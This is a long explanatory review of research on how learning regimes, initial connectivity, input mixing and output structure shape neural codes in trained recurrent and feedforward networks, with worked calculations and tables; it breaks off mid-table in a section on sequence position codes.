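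### Dividing the readout by γ

Each output of the network is

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{N\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\,\phi_i(t),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ and $V_i$ is its readout weight. Rates and starting readout weights are both of the order of 1. The average of $V_i\phi_i$ over all neurons measures how well the activity is aligned with the readout. The output is this alignment divided by γ, so an output of 1 needs an alignment of γ.

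In a network of 1,024 neurons, the products $V_i\phi_i$ are positive about as often as negative before training, so their sum has a magnitude of about √1,024 = 32 and their average a magnitude of about 0.03. With γ = 1, this chance alignment gives an output of only about 0.03, so training has to raise the alignment 32-fold to reach an output of 1. With γ = 0.1, an increase of about threefold is enough. With γ = 0.01, chance alignment already gives outputs of about ±3.

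The readout could supply the missing alignment by itself if each $V_i$ moved towards its neuron's rate. An output of 1 requires a shift of about γ per weight, which is roughly 1 percent of a typical weight at γ = 0.01 and 100 percent at γ = 1. Training penalizes large weights, and it adjusts the input, recurrent and readout weights together. At γ = 1, the penalty is therefore smaller if the recurrent weights also change so that the activity lines up with the readout. At γ = 0.01, the recurrent weights can stay almost exactly as they were.

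### What the trained network minimises

Clark and colleagues trained by gradient descent with small random kicks to the weights. If the kicks are weak and training lasts long enough, the result is like a random draw from all the weight settings that perform the task, with small weights more likely than large ones. In a large network, nearly all such draws share the same population-level activity, which the researchers can calculate in advance. They describe it by the matrix

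$$C(t,t') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(t)\,\phi_i(t'),$$

whose entries measure how similar the population's activity is at two times. The matching matrix for the task, $C_y(t,t')$, multiplies the required outputs at the two times and adds up the products over all outputs. The trained network has the $C$ that minimises

$$S(C) = S_{\text{random}}(C) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C^{-1}C_y\right).$$

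The first term comes from a 1988 theory of random networks by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers. On its own, it is smallest for the activity of a purely random network. The second term is large when the target varies over time in ways that the activity does not.

The second term is also a penalty on large readout weights. For activity with correlations $C$, the smallest readout weights that produce the target have a mean square, summed over the outputs, of $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(C^{-1}C_y)$, and the term is half of this. Training thus balances the penalty on large readout weights against a penalty on recurrent weights that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

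Suppose the target is a single pattern over time with strength 1. A random network's activity has a strength of 0.01 along that pattern, and restructuring the recurrent weights would raise it to 0.5. The trace would then fall from 100 to 2. This would lower the second term by 49 (from 50 to 1) at γ = 1, but by only 0.49 (from 0.5 to 0.01) at γ = 0.1. Restructuring raises the first term by the same amount in both cases. If that amount is 5, restructuring lowers the total at γ = 1 but raises it at γ = 0.1.

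For networks without a nonlinearity, the minimum has an exact formula. Let the input be white noise, which contains all frequencies equally, and let $T(\omega)$ be the power that the task demands at frequency $\omega$. The gain parameter $g$ sets the strength of the random recurrent weights, whose typical size is $g/\sqrt{N}$. The power of the trained network's activity is then

$$C(\omega) = \frac{1+2\gamma^2g^2T+\sqrt{1+4\gamma^2(1+\omega^2)\,T}}{2\,(1+\omega^2-g^2-\gamma^2g^4T)}.$$

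Clark and colleagues used a target with $T = 1$ at its peak, $\omega = 1$, and $T \approx 0.01$ at $\omega = 0$. With $g = 0.8$ and γ near zero, the formula gives a power of 0.74 at the target frequency and 2.78 at zero frequency. Raising γ to 1 increases the power at the target frequency to 2.78, but at zero frequency only to 2.85. Learning therefore amplifies the frequency that the task needs and barely changes the rest of the random network's activity.

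In this theory, each neuron's response profile is drawn independently from the same distribution. The distribution of input currents is Gaussian when γ is near zero, but becomes non-Gaussian as γ grows and profiles that help with the task become more common. A population can therefore acquire task-specific structure without splitting into separate groups, although the theory also allows the single distribution to have several peaks.

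### One period of a sine wave

A linear network can only filter its input, so Clark and colleagues used nonlinear networks for a task that requires generating a rhythm without input. Networks of 2,500 neurons had to produce a two-dimensional sinusoidal output for one period lasting ten time constants. The researchers trained ten networks at each combination of γ and $g$, keeping $g$ above 1, where random networks are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in activity grow quickly. After training, they ran the networks for a total of 50 time constants.

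The networks fitted the training period well at every γ. When γ is small, the activity stays chaotic, but the readout can still combine one period of 2,500 irregular traces into a sine wave. These readout weights fit only that stretch of activity, so the output stops following the sine wave once the period ends. Above a critical γ, the network settles into a cycle and keeps oscillating. The critical value is higher when $g$ is larger, because stronger random connections produce more vigorous chaos. The theory predicted this boundary accurately. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a network that learns slowly through feedback, where the network passes from chaos to a stable state once the feedback reaches a critical strength.

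The change is visible in the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix, which describe how strongly the connections feed patterns of activity back to themselves and whether those patterns rotate. In a random network they fill a disc of radius $g$. Increasing γ pulls one pair out of the disc, and this pair carries the oscillation. The learned change in any single weight is smaller than the random part by a factor of about √N, but the learned changes add up, while the random weights mostly cancel. Suppose a neuron has 1,024 inputs with random weights of ±1/32 from neurons firing at a rate of 1. Because the signs are random, the total input is only about 32 × 1/32 = 1. If learning shifts every weight in the same direction by 1/1,024, about 3 percent of its size, the changes also total 1.

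Single neurons at small γ fluctuate smoothly but irregularly. At large γ, each follows a sine wave, flattened by the activation function, and the neurons differ only in phase. This is a strongly structured code, but if the phases are evenly spread, the neurons form a ring with no groups. The ePAIRS test that Dubreuil and colleagues used looks for neurons crowded into similar directions, so it would not detect this structure.

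The dimensionality of the activity first rises with γ and then falls. Clark and colleagues measure it by the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each independent direction. If chaos spreads its variance evenly over 20 directions, at 0.05 each, the ratio is 20. If learning adds a weak oscillation in two further directions, also at 0.05 each, the ratio rises to 22. If the oscillation then grows to 0.4 in each of its directions and the chaos shrinks to 0.01 in each of the 20, the ratio falls to about 3.1. A pure sinusoidal oscillation has a ratio of 2, and the trained networks approached that value. Because the ratio can take the same value during the rise and the fall, a moderately high dimensionality doesn't show which phase a network is in.

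Networks with codes ranging from nearly random to fully organized by the task can all perform well over the training period, and their performance differs only beyond it. Stronger restructuring can also make generalisation worse, as Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used a similar γ and tested each network on trials twice as long, or with delays twice as long, as in training. On three of their four tasks, including one in which an input specified the frequency of the sine wave to produce, a larger γ gave larger errors on the longer trials. They suggest that networks with stronger restructuring overfitted the training trials.

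The two sine-wave tests measure slightly different things. Clark and colleagues tested whether the activity returns exactly to an earlier state, while Huang and colleagues measured the distance from the target at every moment. A network that oscillates indefinitely at a slightly wrong frequency passes the first test, but its phase error grows steadily. While that error is small, the squared error is about seven times larger in the second half of a doubled trial than in the first. This would explain large errors, but not why they grew with γ. Huang and colleagues also trained without a penalty on large weights and stopped soon after the error fell below a threshold, whereas Clark and colleagues used a penalty throughout. Restructuring may help a network generalise only when something in the training also keeps the weights small.

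### Reaching movements and motor cortex

Clark and colleagues then trained networks to reproduce the activity of eight muscles, recorded with electrodes while a macaque made 27 different reaches, some straight and some curved around obstacles. Each network received six numbers that identified the reach, which the researchers derived from the monkey's brain activity before the movement, and a hold cue that switched off shortly before the movement began. Each network had 1,024 neurons with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and the researchers trained five networks for each combination of γ and $g$.

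Networks reproduced the muscle signals well at all settings, with somewhat larger errors when both γ and $g$ were small. As in the sine-wave task, increasing γ pulled eigenvalues out of the random disc, but here there were several, many in complex-conjugate pairs that produce rotating activity. In one network (with $g$ = 1 and γ = 0.3), removing these outliers badly damaged the output, while removing eigenvalues inside the disc made almost no difference. When $g$ was large, the dimensionality of the activity again rose and then fell with γ. There, the inputs do not suppress the chaos at small γ, so chaotic and task-related activity coexist at intermediate γ.

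The researchers also had recordings from the monkey's motor and premotor cortex during the same reaches. They compared the correlation structure of each network's activity with that of the recordings, from 400 milliseconds before movement onset to 400 milliseconds after. Networks with γ near zero matched poorly. The match improved sharply as γ rose, and for most settings with $g$ above 1 it peaked at γ around 0.1 and then declined. By the earlier calculation, γ = 0.1 requires only about three times the alignment expected by chance.

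Single neurons gave a similar result. When γ was small, a model neuron responded similarly on all 27 reaches, especially if $g$ was 1 or less. At intermediate γ, responses differed between reaches about as much as they did in the cortex, and at the largest γ with $g$ above 1, they differed more than in the cortex. The improvement over near-random networks held for every similarity measure tested, but the decline at large γ was weaker with some of them. The comparison uses one monkey, and the theory's equations are still too hard to solve for this task, so the result comes from simulations.

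Clark and colleagues suggest why learning might restructure the brain's recurrent connections only a little. A synapse onto a readout neuron can learn from the activity of the two neurons it connects, but the brain would have to send errors backwards through time to adjust recurrent connections as gradient descent does. If that is hard for biological circuits, they may change their random connections only as much as a task requires. The reaching data are consistent with this idea but do not test it.

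### Networks that solve the same task differently

With a fixed γ, the theory predicts that large networks trained separately have the same population activity, although their weights and single neurons differ. Much of the evidence for variety between networks comes from smaller networks. Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks, usually with 128 neurons each, on four tasks and compared the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 50 networks per setting. For behaviour, they measured how widely errors on the lengthened trials varied across networks. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that maps each network's activity at one moment to its activity at the next, then measured the distance between the rules after rotating them to give the closest match. For weights, they measured the distance between recurrent matrices after reordering the neurons to give the closest match.

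As γ increased, the trained networks became more alike in their dynamics but more varied in their weights and in their errors on lengthened trials. When γ is small, each network relies on its own random features, so the dynamics differ between networks, but the weights stay close to their starting distribution. When γ is large, the networks converge on similar dynamics, but each network's weights move far from their own starting values. Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and errors, as the theory predicts if the differences between small networks are partly chance effects of their size. Clark and colleagues note that a cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, so these chance effects should largely average out in a brain. They propose that individuals differ partly because learning restructures their networks to different degrees.

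Huang and colleagues also made the tasks harder by adding independent input and output channels. The weights then moved further from their starting values, and the networks' dynamics became more alike. A harder task therefore pushes a network towards rich learning even if its initialization stays the same. This makes it harder to separate the task from the training conditions as explanations of structure, since the task partly determines how rich the learning is.

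The size of the readout weights acts much like γ. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, write the output as

$$z = \rho\,\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the readout vector, $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the activity vector, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If the activity cannot shrink much, large readout weights require a small correlation, or the output would be too big. The two descriptions agree in the example with 1,024 neurons. The starting readout vector, including the division by $N\gamma$, has length 1/(32γ), and the activity has length 32 if the rates are close to 1. An output of 1 then needs a correlation of γ.

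On five tasks, Schuessler and colleagues found that small starting readout weights gave *aligned* networks, in which the directions with the most activity also produce the output. Large starting weights gave *oblique* networks, whose output comes from small components nearly perpendicular to the main activity. One task required an output that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on a pulse at the start. The two strongest directions of activity explained 99 percent of the output's variance in the aligned network but only 0.5 percent in the oblique network, where it took eight directions to pass 90 percent. The oblique network's main activity rotated the same way whether the output rotated clockwise or anticlockwise.

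Oblique networks differed more from one another than aligned ones did, because the task constrains their main activity only weakly. Oblique networks also suppressed noise in the output direction, which their large readout weights would otherwise amplify. Schuessler and colleagues show that lazy solutions like those of feedforward networks are unstable in recurrent networks. When activity is noisy during training, a second, slower phase of learning replaces them with oblique ones. The sine-wave networks at small γ, which fitted one period and then lost the rhythm, were trained without this noise. Standard software starts with large readout weights, so training with noise under its default settings produces oblique networks.

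Recordings from monkeys fall at different points on this scale. Schuessler and colleagues fitted the readout weights that best reconstruct hand or finger velocity from motor cortex activity, then calculated ρ, the correlation between those weights and the activity. ρ was 0.04 to 0.07 during pedal turning, 0.13 in two reaching tasks, and 0.17 to 0.23 in brain-computer interface experiments, where the experimenters choose the readout and usually place it along the strongest directions of activity. These differences are moderate compared with those between the simulated regimes, and the data sets differ in their numbers of neurons.

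Some tasks allow several distinct mechanisms even when the network starts from ordinary random weights. The revised version of *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes 90 networks of 100 neurons that received three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and had to output whether the sum was divisible by 3. The task has no context cue, but the mapping is flexible because the correct response to the last number depends on the two before it.

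Some networks oscillated and stored the running total in the phase of the oscillation. In an idealized version, a 1 advances the phase by a third of a cycle and a 2 by two thirds. The sequence 1, 2, 0 advances it by one full cycle, back to where it would have been without the inputs, which means the total is divisible by three. The sequence 2, 2, 1 advances it by five thirds of a cycle, which leaves it two thirds of a cycle ahead. Other networks did not oscillate and moved between stable states arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. Another network oscillated fast along a star-shaped path and ended in nine clusters of states instead of three.

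The 90 networks combined two activation functions, three time constants and three noise levels, with five random starts each, so we can't tell from them how much of the variety comes from the random start alone. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings also found qualitatively different solutions on several tasks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks trained to switch between rhythms.

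Ordinary training may still find only some of the possible solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks one after another and penalized each for activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks' activity. Networks normally hold information in stable states on these tasks, but the new solutions kept it in directions of activity that changed over time and encoded the task variables more nonlinearly. Some of them performed better than the usual solutions on difficult conditions outside the training set.

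### The rank of the connections before and after training

How much a recurrent network changes during learning depends on the structure of its initial weights as well as their size. *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits* (Liu, Baratin and colleagues, 2024) compared networks whose random initial weights differed in rank but had the same overall size. Ten networks per setting were trained on each of four tasks: a two-choice decision, delayed match-to-sample, a context-dependent decision, and recognizing handwritten digits from a sequence of inputs. On all four, networks with low-rank initial weights changed more, both in their weights and in how similarly they represented different inputs. Initial weights modelled on biological circuits, including one set based on electron-microscope data, had a lower effective rank than random ones and also led to richer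 learning.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear network with two layers. Low-rank initial weights favour a few directions in input space, and a randomly chosen task is unlikely to depend on them. With 100 input features and rank-one initial weights, the squared overlap between the favoured direction and the one the task needs averages 1/100, so the weights have to change a lot. High-rank initial weights cover all directions, including the useful one, so they need to change less. Low-rank initial weights also need little change if they already match the task. The amount a code changes during learning therefore doesn't show how structured it is, because learning can look lazy in a circuit that evolution or earlier experience has prepared for the task, even though the circuit's code is highly specific to that task.

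Weights that start out random may also serve a function after training. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used reward to train networks to move along a virtual track and stop in a short reward zone. On half the trials, no cue marked the zone, so the network had to track its own position by summing its speed over time. That running total is a weighted sum of the inputs, much like the accumulated evidence in the perceptual decision task, for which rank-one networks suffice.

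The researchers split the recurrent matrix of a trained 512-neuron network into 512 rank-one components, ordered by strength, and rebuilt it from only the strongest. The first two components carried the network's estimate of its location. With five components, the network earned more than 75 percent of the rewards, but it needed about 224 to pass 99 percent. At half the usual speeds, a network rebuilt from 128 components earned no rewards on trials without a cue.

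Hawes and Nolan traced the difference to error correction. When they changed the speed for a single time step, the location estimate in the first two components became wrong, and the full network corrected it at the next step. Networks cut down to two components did not correct it. The correction came from many weak components acting together on the first two, and removing those inputs reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero. They found the same division of roles in a two-dimensional maze.

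This is consistent with the earlier finding that a few components can replace the learned part of the connections. That earlier work kept the random starting matrix whole and simplified only the changes that training had made to it, whereas Hawes and Nolan truncated the entire trained matrix, including whatever remained of the random start. Training could have made a low-rank change that relies on a high-rank random background, and removing the weak components would then damage that background as well. Truncating only the learned changes in the location task would show whether the correction signals are themselves learned.

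## How the form of the inputs and the number of outputs change the learned code

An experimenter can leave the starting weights and the parameter γ alone and change the network's inputs and required outputs instead. In the context-dependent networks of Mante and colleagues and Dubreuil and colleagues, each feature arrived on its own input line, and the network gave one answer per trial. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, tested what happens when the inputs mix the variables and when the network has to give several answers at once. They revised the work in January 2026 as *When and why modular representations emerge*, and its conclusions cover complex behaviour more generally.

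### Two contexts and up to 20 tasks

Their network is feedforward, with 600 input neurons, 200 hidden neurons that use the activation function $[x]_+$, and one output per task. Each stimulus has seven binary features, three relevant and four irrelevant. With two contexts, this makes 2 × 2⁷ = 256 different stimuli.

A task sorts the stimuli into two classes, using one randomly chosen rule in context 1 and another in context 2. Each rule classifies a stimulus by the sign of a weighted sum of the three relevant features. Johnston and Fusi compare this to choosing fruit, where the right ripeness depends on whether the shopper wants to eat it now or later in the week. A network with ten tasks makes ten such classifications of every stimulus.

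The researchers also varied the form of the input. At one extreme, each variable changes the input along its own direction, so the input is low-dimensional. At the other, every combination of variables has a direction to itself. A parameter $t$ blends the two:

$$r = t\,r_{\text{separate}} + (1-t)\,r_{\text{mixed}}.$$

With fully mixed inputs ($t = 0$), a weighted sum of the inputs can already sort the 256 stimuli in any way. The flexible mapping is then no harder than a fixed one, as in the earlier case where each combination of stimulus and context had its own input line.

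### Separate neurons and separate subspaces

A network can represent two contexts separately in two ways. In *explicit modularity*, different neurons are active in different contexts. In *implicit modularity*, the same neurons are active in both contexts, but their joint activity occupies a different subspace in each.

Suppose two neurons carry feature $x$ in context 1 and feature $y$ in context 2, and allow negative rates for simplicity. In an explicitly modular code, their activity is $(x, 0)$ in context 1 and $(0, y)$ in context 2. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives $(x, x)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-y, y)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons are now active in both contexts, but their joint activity still lies along two perpendicular lines, so a readout can respond to one and not the other. Explicit modularity implies implicit modularity, but the rotated code shows that the reverse is false.

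Johnston and Fusi measure explicit modularity by the share of hidden neurons whose average activity is below 0.01 in one context but not in the other. For implicit modularity, they first find the directions that the activity occupies in each context. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those $P_1$ and $P_2$ directions, the overlap of the two subspaces is

$$o = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(U_1^T U_2 U_2^T U_1)}{\min(P_1, P_2)},$$

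which is 1 when one subspace contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A small overlap is not enough to show that context is special. In a fully unstructured code, the activity in the two contexts lies in perpendicular subspaces, but so does the activity for the two values of any other feature. The researchers therefore calculate the overlap for every other feature too, and define *subspace specialisation* as

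$$\left[\log \frac{\bar{o}_{\text{other features}}}{\bar{o}_{\text{context}}}\right]_+.$$

If the average overlap is 0.6 for the other features and 0.3 for context, the specialisation is log 2, or about 0.69. If both overlaps are 0.05, the specialisation is zero.

The trained networks fell into three groups.

| Inputs | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per variable | Separate neurons for each context | Separate neurons for each context |
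| Strongly mixed | Unstructured code | Shared neurons, separate subspaces |

With low-dimensional inputs, context-specific neurons appeared whether the network had one task or 20. As the inputs became more mixed, these neurons disappeared at a critical value of $t$. Beyond that value, networks with many tasks still kept the contexts in separate subspaces, and only networks with few tasks had an unstructured code.

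Johnston and Fusi counted a network as explicitly modular if more than 5 percent of its hidden neurons were specific to one context. With 200 hidden neurons, 11 are enough, so a network that barely meets this threshold may consist mostly of neurons that respond in both contexts.

The activation function can also determine which of the two kinds of modularity appears. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. With softplus, a smooth version of $[x]_+$, single neurons specialised in particular tasks, but with the hyperbolic tangent, the separation between tasks appeared only in subspaces.

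### Why the split by context survives

Johnston and Fusi use a smaller problem to explain the effect of adding tasks. It has two relevant features, $x$ and $y$, and a context, each with two values, which gives eight stimuli. Suppose the answer to a task is $x$ in context 1 and $y$ in context 2. Like the context-dependent decision task, this task contains the XOR problem, so no weighted sum of the variables solves it.

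A network can get around this by dividing the eight stimuli into two sets of four and giving each set its own neurons. This works if a weighted sum can sort the stimuli within each set. Dividing by context always works, because the rule within each context is a weighted sum. For this task, dividing by the value of $x$ also works. Among the four stimuli with $x = +1$, the answer is −1 only when the context is 2 and $y = -1$, and a weighted sum can separate one corner of a square from the other three. Dividing by the value of $y$ works for the same reason.

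Suppose we add a second task, whose answer is $x$ in context 1 and $-x$ in context 2. Among the stimuli with $y = +1$, this task is the XOR problem again, so dividing by $y$ no longer works. A third task can rule out dividing by $x$ in the same way.

| Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Divide by $x$ | Divide by $y$ | Divide by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $y$ | Works | Works | Works |
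| $x$ | $-x$ | Works | Fails | Works |
| $y$ | $-y$ | Fails | Works | Works |

All the tasks share one hidden layer, so a single division has to serve them all, and after these three tasks only the division by context is left. Johnston and Fusi calculate how quickly the alternatives run out if every rule follows one randomly chosen feature or its negative. With $D$ relevant features, the expected number of features that still work after $T$ tasks is

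$$D\left[1 - \left(\frac{D-1}{D}\right)^2 + \frac{D-1}{2D^2}\right]^T.$$

With three relevant features, the bracket equals 2/3, so on average two alternatives remain after one task, 0.4 after five and 0.05 after ten. With five features, only 0.08 remain after five tasks. The trained networks followed this pattern when their inputs were low-dimensional. Their subspace specialisation increased with the number of tasks and the number of relevant features.

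The argument is only a partial explanation. After a single task, several divisions of the stimuli still work, yet networks with low-dimensional inputs developed context-specific neurons even then, so something else must favour the division by context. The argument also covers only codes that divide the stimuli, while a fully unstructured code solves every task without dividing them. However, an unstructured code needs more dimensions. For three features in two contexts, a modular code needs seven dimensions, three per context and one for the context itself, while a code that represents all 16 combinations independently needs 15. For ten features, the numbers are 21 and 2,047.

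With strongly mixed inputs, the network has no need to divide anything, and Johnston and Fusi expect the structure of the hidden layer to come from the required outputs. They estimate the dimensionality of the outputs for $T$ tasks, $C$ contexts and $D$ relevant features as

$$\frac{T}{1 + (T-1)/(CD)}.$$

For two contexts and three features, this gives 1 for one task, 4 for ten tasks and 4.8 for 20, with a ceiling of 6. A single output is one number, so it varies along the same line in both contexts. Ten outputs follow ten rules in context 1 and ten unrelated rules in context 2, so they vary in largely different directions in the two contexts, and the hidden layer separates the contexts in the same way. With fewer relevant features, the outputs separate after fewer tasks. Networks with mixed inputs showed this pattern, while networks with low-dimensional inputs showed the opposite.

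Even the modular networks kept some random mixing of features. Johnston and Fusi trained linear readouts to sort the stimuli of a single context into arbitrary classes, which requires nonlinear mixtures of the features. The readouts performed above chance on every network, although no task needed these mixtures within a context. The mixtures came either from the inputs or from the random starting weights.

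### A race between the two parts of the input

Johnston and Fusi attribute the context-specific neurons to competition between solutions during training. Earlier research on feedforward networks had found that a solution learned slightly faster than its competitors comes to dominate, and that context-specific neurons are the fastest solution when a network learns one contextual task from low-dimensional inputs.

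To test this, they trained two networks for each value of $t$, one on only the low-dimensional part of the blended input and the other on only the mixed part, each at the strength it had in the blend. They then compared the two networks' average errors over training. The share of context-specific neurons in the full network began to fall at about the value of $t$ where the mixed part started to give faster learning.

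Irrelevant features slow down learning from the mixed part, because they multiply the number of combinations. In the experiment, context-specific neurons therefore survived in more strongly mixed inputs when more features were irrelevant. A rough calculation gives the same trend. With four irrelevant features, the low-dimensional part spreads its variance over nine variables (the two contexts have one each) and the mixed part spreads its variance over 256 combinations. The two have equal variance per direction when

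$$\frac{t^2}{9} = \frac{(1-t)^2}{256},$$

which gives $t \approx 0.16$. Without irrelevant features, there are five variables and 16 combinations, and the balance point rises to $t \approx 0.36$. The calculation ignores how useful each direction is for the tasks, so the exact values mean little.

Networks with starting weights of standard deviation 0.001, 0.02 and 0.8 all lost their context-specific neurons, but at different degrees of mixing. Their results were otherwise similar.

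All these networks were feedforward. Recurrent connections can mix variables that arrive separately, so the form of the external input may matter less in a recurrent network. Still, Johnston and Fusi's results suggest a limit to the findings of Dubreuil and colleagues, whose networks for the context-dependent task had low-dimensional inputs. With strongly mixed inputs, a single population might pass the resampling test on the same task.

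### Learning something new afterwards

The learned code also affects what a network can learn next. Johnston and Fusi trained networks in two contexts and then gave them one more thing to learn.

Networks learned a new task in the same two contexts faster when their inputs were low-dimensional and when they had already learned many tasks. A new context could be *related*, with a new cue but the same rules as one of the old contexts, or *unrelated*, with new random rules. Networks with low-dimensional inputs learned related contexts faster because they could reuse the old context's subspace and only had to learn to link the new cue to it.

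The evidence is weaker for Johnston and Fusi's conclusion that unstructured codes are better for unrelated contexts. Among networks that had first learned a single task, those with fully mixed inputs learned the new context faster than those with low-dimensional inputs. Across all the numbers of tasks and degrees of mixing, however, the pattern was uneven, and they report that less mixed inputs tended to speed learning here too. The experiment also varied the inputs instead of the code itself, and the network still received the same inputs while learning the new context, so the results can't fully separate the benefit of a modular code from the benefit of simple inputs.

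In another test, the researchers held one irrelevant feature constant throughout training and then changed it. Performance after the change depended almost entirely on the form of the inputs. Networks with low-dimensional inputs performed well, while those with mixed inputs did much worse, however many tasks they had learned. In a fully mixed input, changing one feature moves every stimulus to a direction that did not occur in training.

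Recurrent networks give some related evidence. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares two recurrent networks as they learn tasks in sequence, one divided by its designers into parts for different tasks and the other undivided. When the starting weights led to high-dimensional activity, the two networks organised their activity in much the same way. When the starting weights led to low-dimensional activity, the divided network used subspaces that overlapped more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones, and the undivided network showed this pattern less clearly. Because the designers built in the division, the experiment doesn't show when training would create one.

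### Variables that never reach their extremes together

Besides dividing neurons by context, a network can give each variable its own group of neurons. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when a network should separate its variables in this way, on tasks that involve no flexible mapping.

Their theory covers a population of neurons that encodes several variables so that a linear readout can recover them exactly. Firing rates cannot be negative, and the population minimises an energy cost, the average squared firing rate plus a penalty on the weights. Each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus an offset that keeps it from going below zero. A larger offset raises the energy cost, so the best code keeps the offset small.

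Consider two variables, $s_1$ and $s_2$, measured from their averages, and a mixed neuron with weights $a$ and $b$. The best code gives each variable its own neurons if, for every pair of non-zero weights,

$$\left(\min\,[a s_1 + b s_2]\right)^2 + 2ab\,\langle s_1 s_2\rangle > a^2 m_1^2 + b^2 m_2^2.$$

The first term is the squared offset of the mixed neuron, evaluated at the minimum of the weighted sum. The second term is the effect of any correlation. On the right, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the distances from each variable's average to its nearer extreme, which determine the offsets of two separate neurons.

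A mixed neuron needs a large offset if both variables can be at their lowest at once. If they can't, a smaller offset is enough for both. For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine combinations. We can then compare a pair of separate neurons with a single neuron that adds or subtracts the two variables, whichever uses less energy.

| Combinations that occur | Correlation | Energy of two separate neurons | Energy of one mixed neuron |
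|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equally often | 0 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| All nine, but pairs of equal values ten times as often | 0.75 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| All except (−1, −1), equally often | −0.23 | 2.75 | 2.50 |

In the second row, the variables are strongly correlated, but separate neurons still have the lower cost because every corner of the square occurs. In the third row, the correlation is weak, but removing one corner gives mixing the lower cost. A single mixed neuron can't encode both variables, so other neurons are needed too. Dorrell and colleagues prove that whenever the mixed neuron has the lower cost, adding a weakly active one and reducing the separate neurons' activity to compensate lowers the total cost.

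For variables to separate in a population that satisfies the condition, their joint range must be nearly rectangular, but they need not be independent. The exact test is whether the outline of the data points encloses an ellipse defined by the data's averages and extremes.

The researchers then trained nonlinear feedforward networks, which the theory does not cover. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places within that region. With an energy cost and non-negative rates, each hidden neuron encoded either the region or the place. Removing corner combinations of region and place from the training images made neurons mix the two variables, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Without the energy cost and non-negative rates, the variables did not separate even when they were independent,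 so the separation depends on these constraints as well as on the inputs.

### Rhythms, rewards and positions in recurrent networks

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea by having linear recurrent networks produce two cosine waves of different frequencies. If the second frequency is twice the first, the two waves never reach −1 together. Their sum never falls below −1.125, so a neuron that adds them needs an offset of 1.125. The square of this offset, 1.27, is less than the total of 2 for two neurons that each carry one wave. If the frequencies are in the ratio 2 to 3, the sum falls to about −1.63 and the squared offset rises to 2.67, so separate neurons are more efficient. If the ratio is irrational, the sum comes arbitrarily close to −2, which makes mixing even less efficient.

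Accordingly, the trained networks mixed the two frequencies when one was a whole multiple of the other and separated them otherwise. Nonlinear recurrent networks with the activation function $[x]_+$ did the same on a harder task, in which they received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce waves at the sum and difference of those frequencies.

In a less artificial test, the researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of randomly connected networks. They controlled which combinations of activity occurred by choosing the inputs to the random networks. Correlations that left the extreme combinations in place hardly affected how well the trained networks separated the variables, but removing those combinations led the networks to mix them.

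Dorrell and colleagues also trained linear recurrent networks to track their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was always in one of two places. As long as some rooms had random rewards, separate neurons encoded position and reward. When every room had fixed rewards, so that some combinations of position and reward never occurred, neurons responded to both. They suggest that this explains two conflicting recordings from entorhinal cortex, a brain area that tracks an animal's position. Rewards distorted the neurons' spatial code in one recording but not in the other.

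Another recurrent network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but could take any combination, and each neuron followed one object. To an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons that followed the third would seem to respond to a mixture of those two, because the third object's position is correlated with theirs. Some apparent mixed selectivity may therefore come from a variable that the experimenter left out.

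Because the theory requires perfect recovery of the variables, a combination that occurs once in a million trials counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed small errors, the best code ignored very rare combinations. Mixing can also be worthwhile just because it saves energy, so finding mixed neurons in a recording does not show that the animal's task required them.

### Position codes for sequences

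Earlier experiments on recurrent networks showed that the required output can change the code even when the inputs stay the same. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained networks on sequences of one to six digits. One recurrent network read the sequence, and a second produced the answer from the first one's final activity. Both used gated recurrent units, whose learned gates control how much old activity to keep.

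The researchers asked whether the final activity was a sum of parts, one for each digit, with each part combining a vector for the digit with a vector for its position. For the sequence 5, 2, 4, the sum would contain parts for "5 in first place", "2 in second place" and "4 in third place". They fitted such sums under several ways of labelling positions, replaced the real activity with the fitted activity, and measured how often the second network still gave the right answer.

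| Task | Answer for 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 | Positions from the left | Positions from the right | Positions from both ends | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
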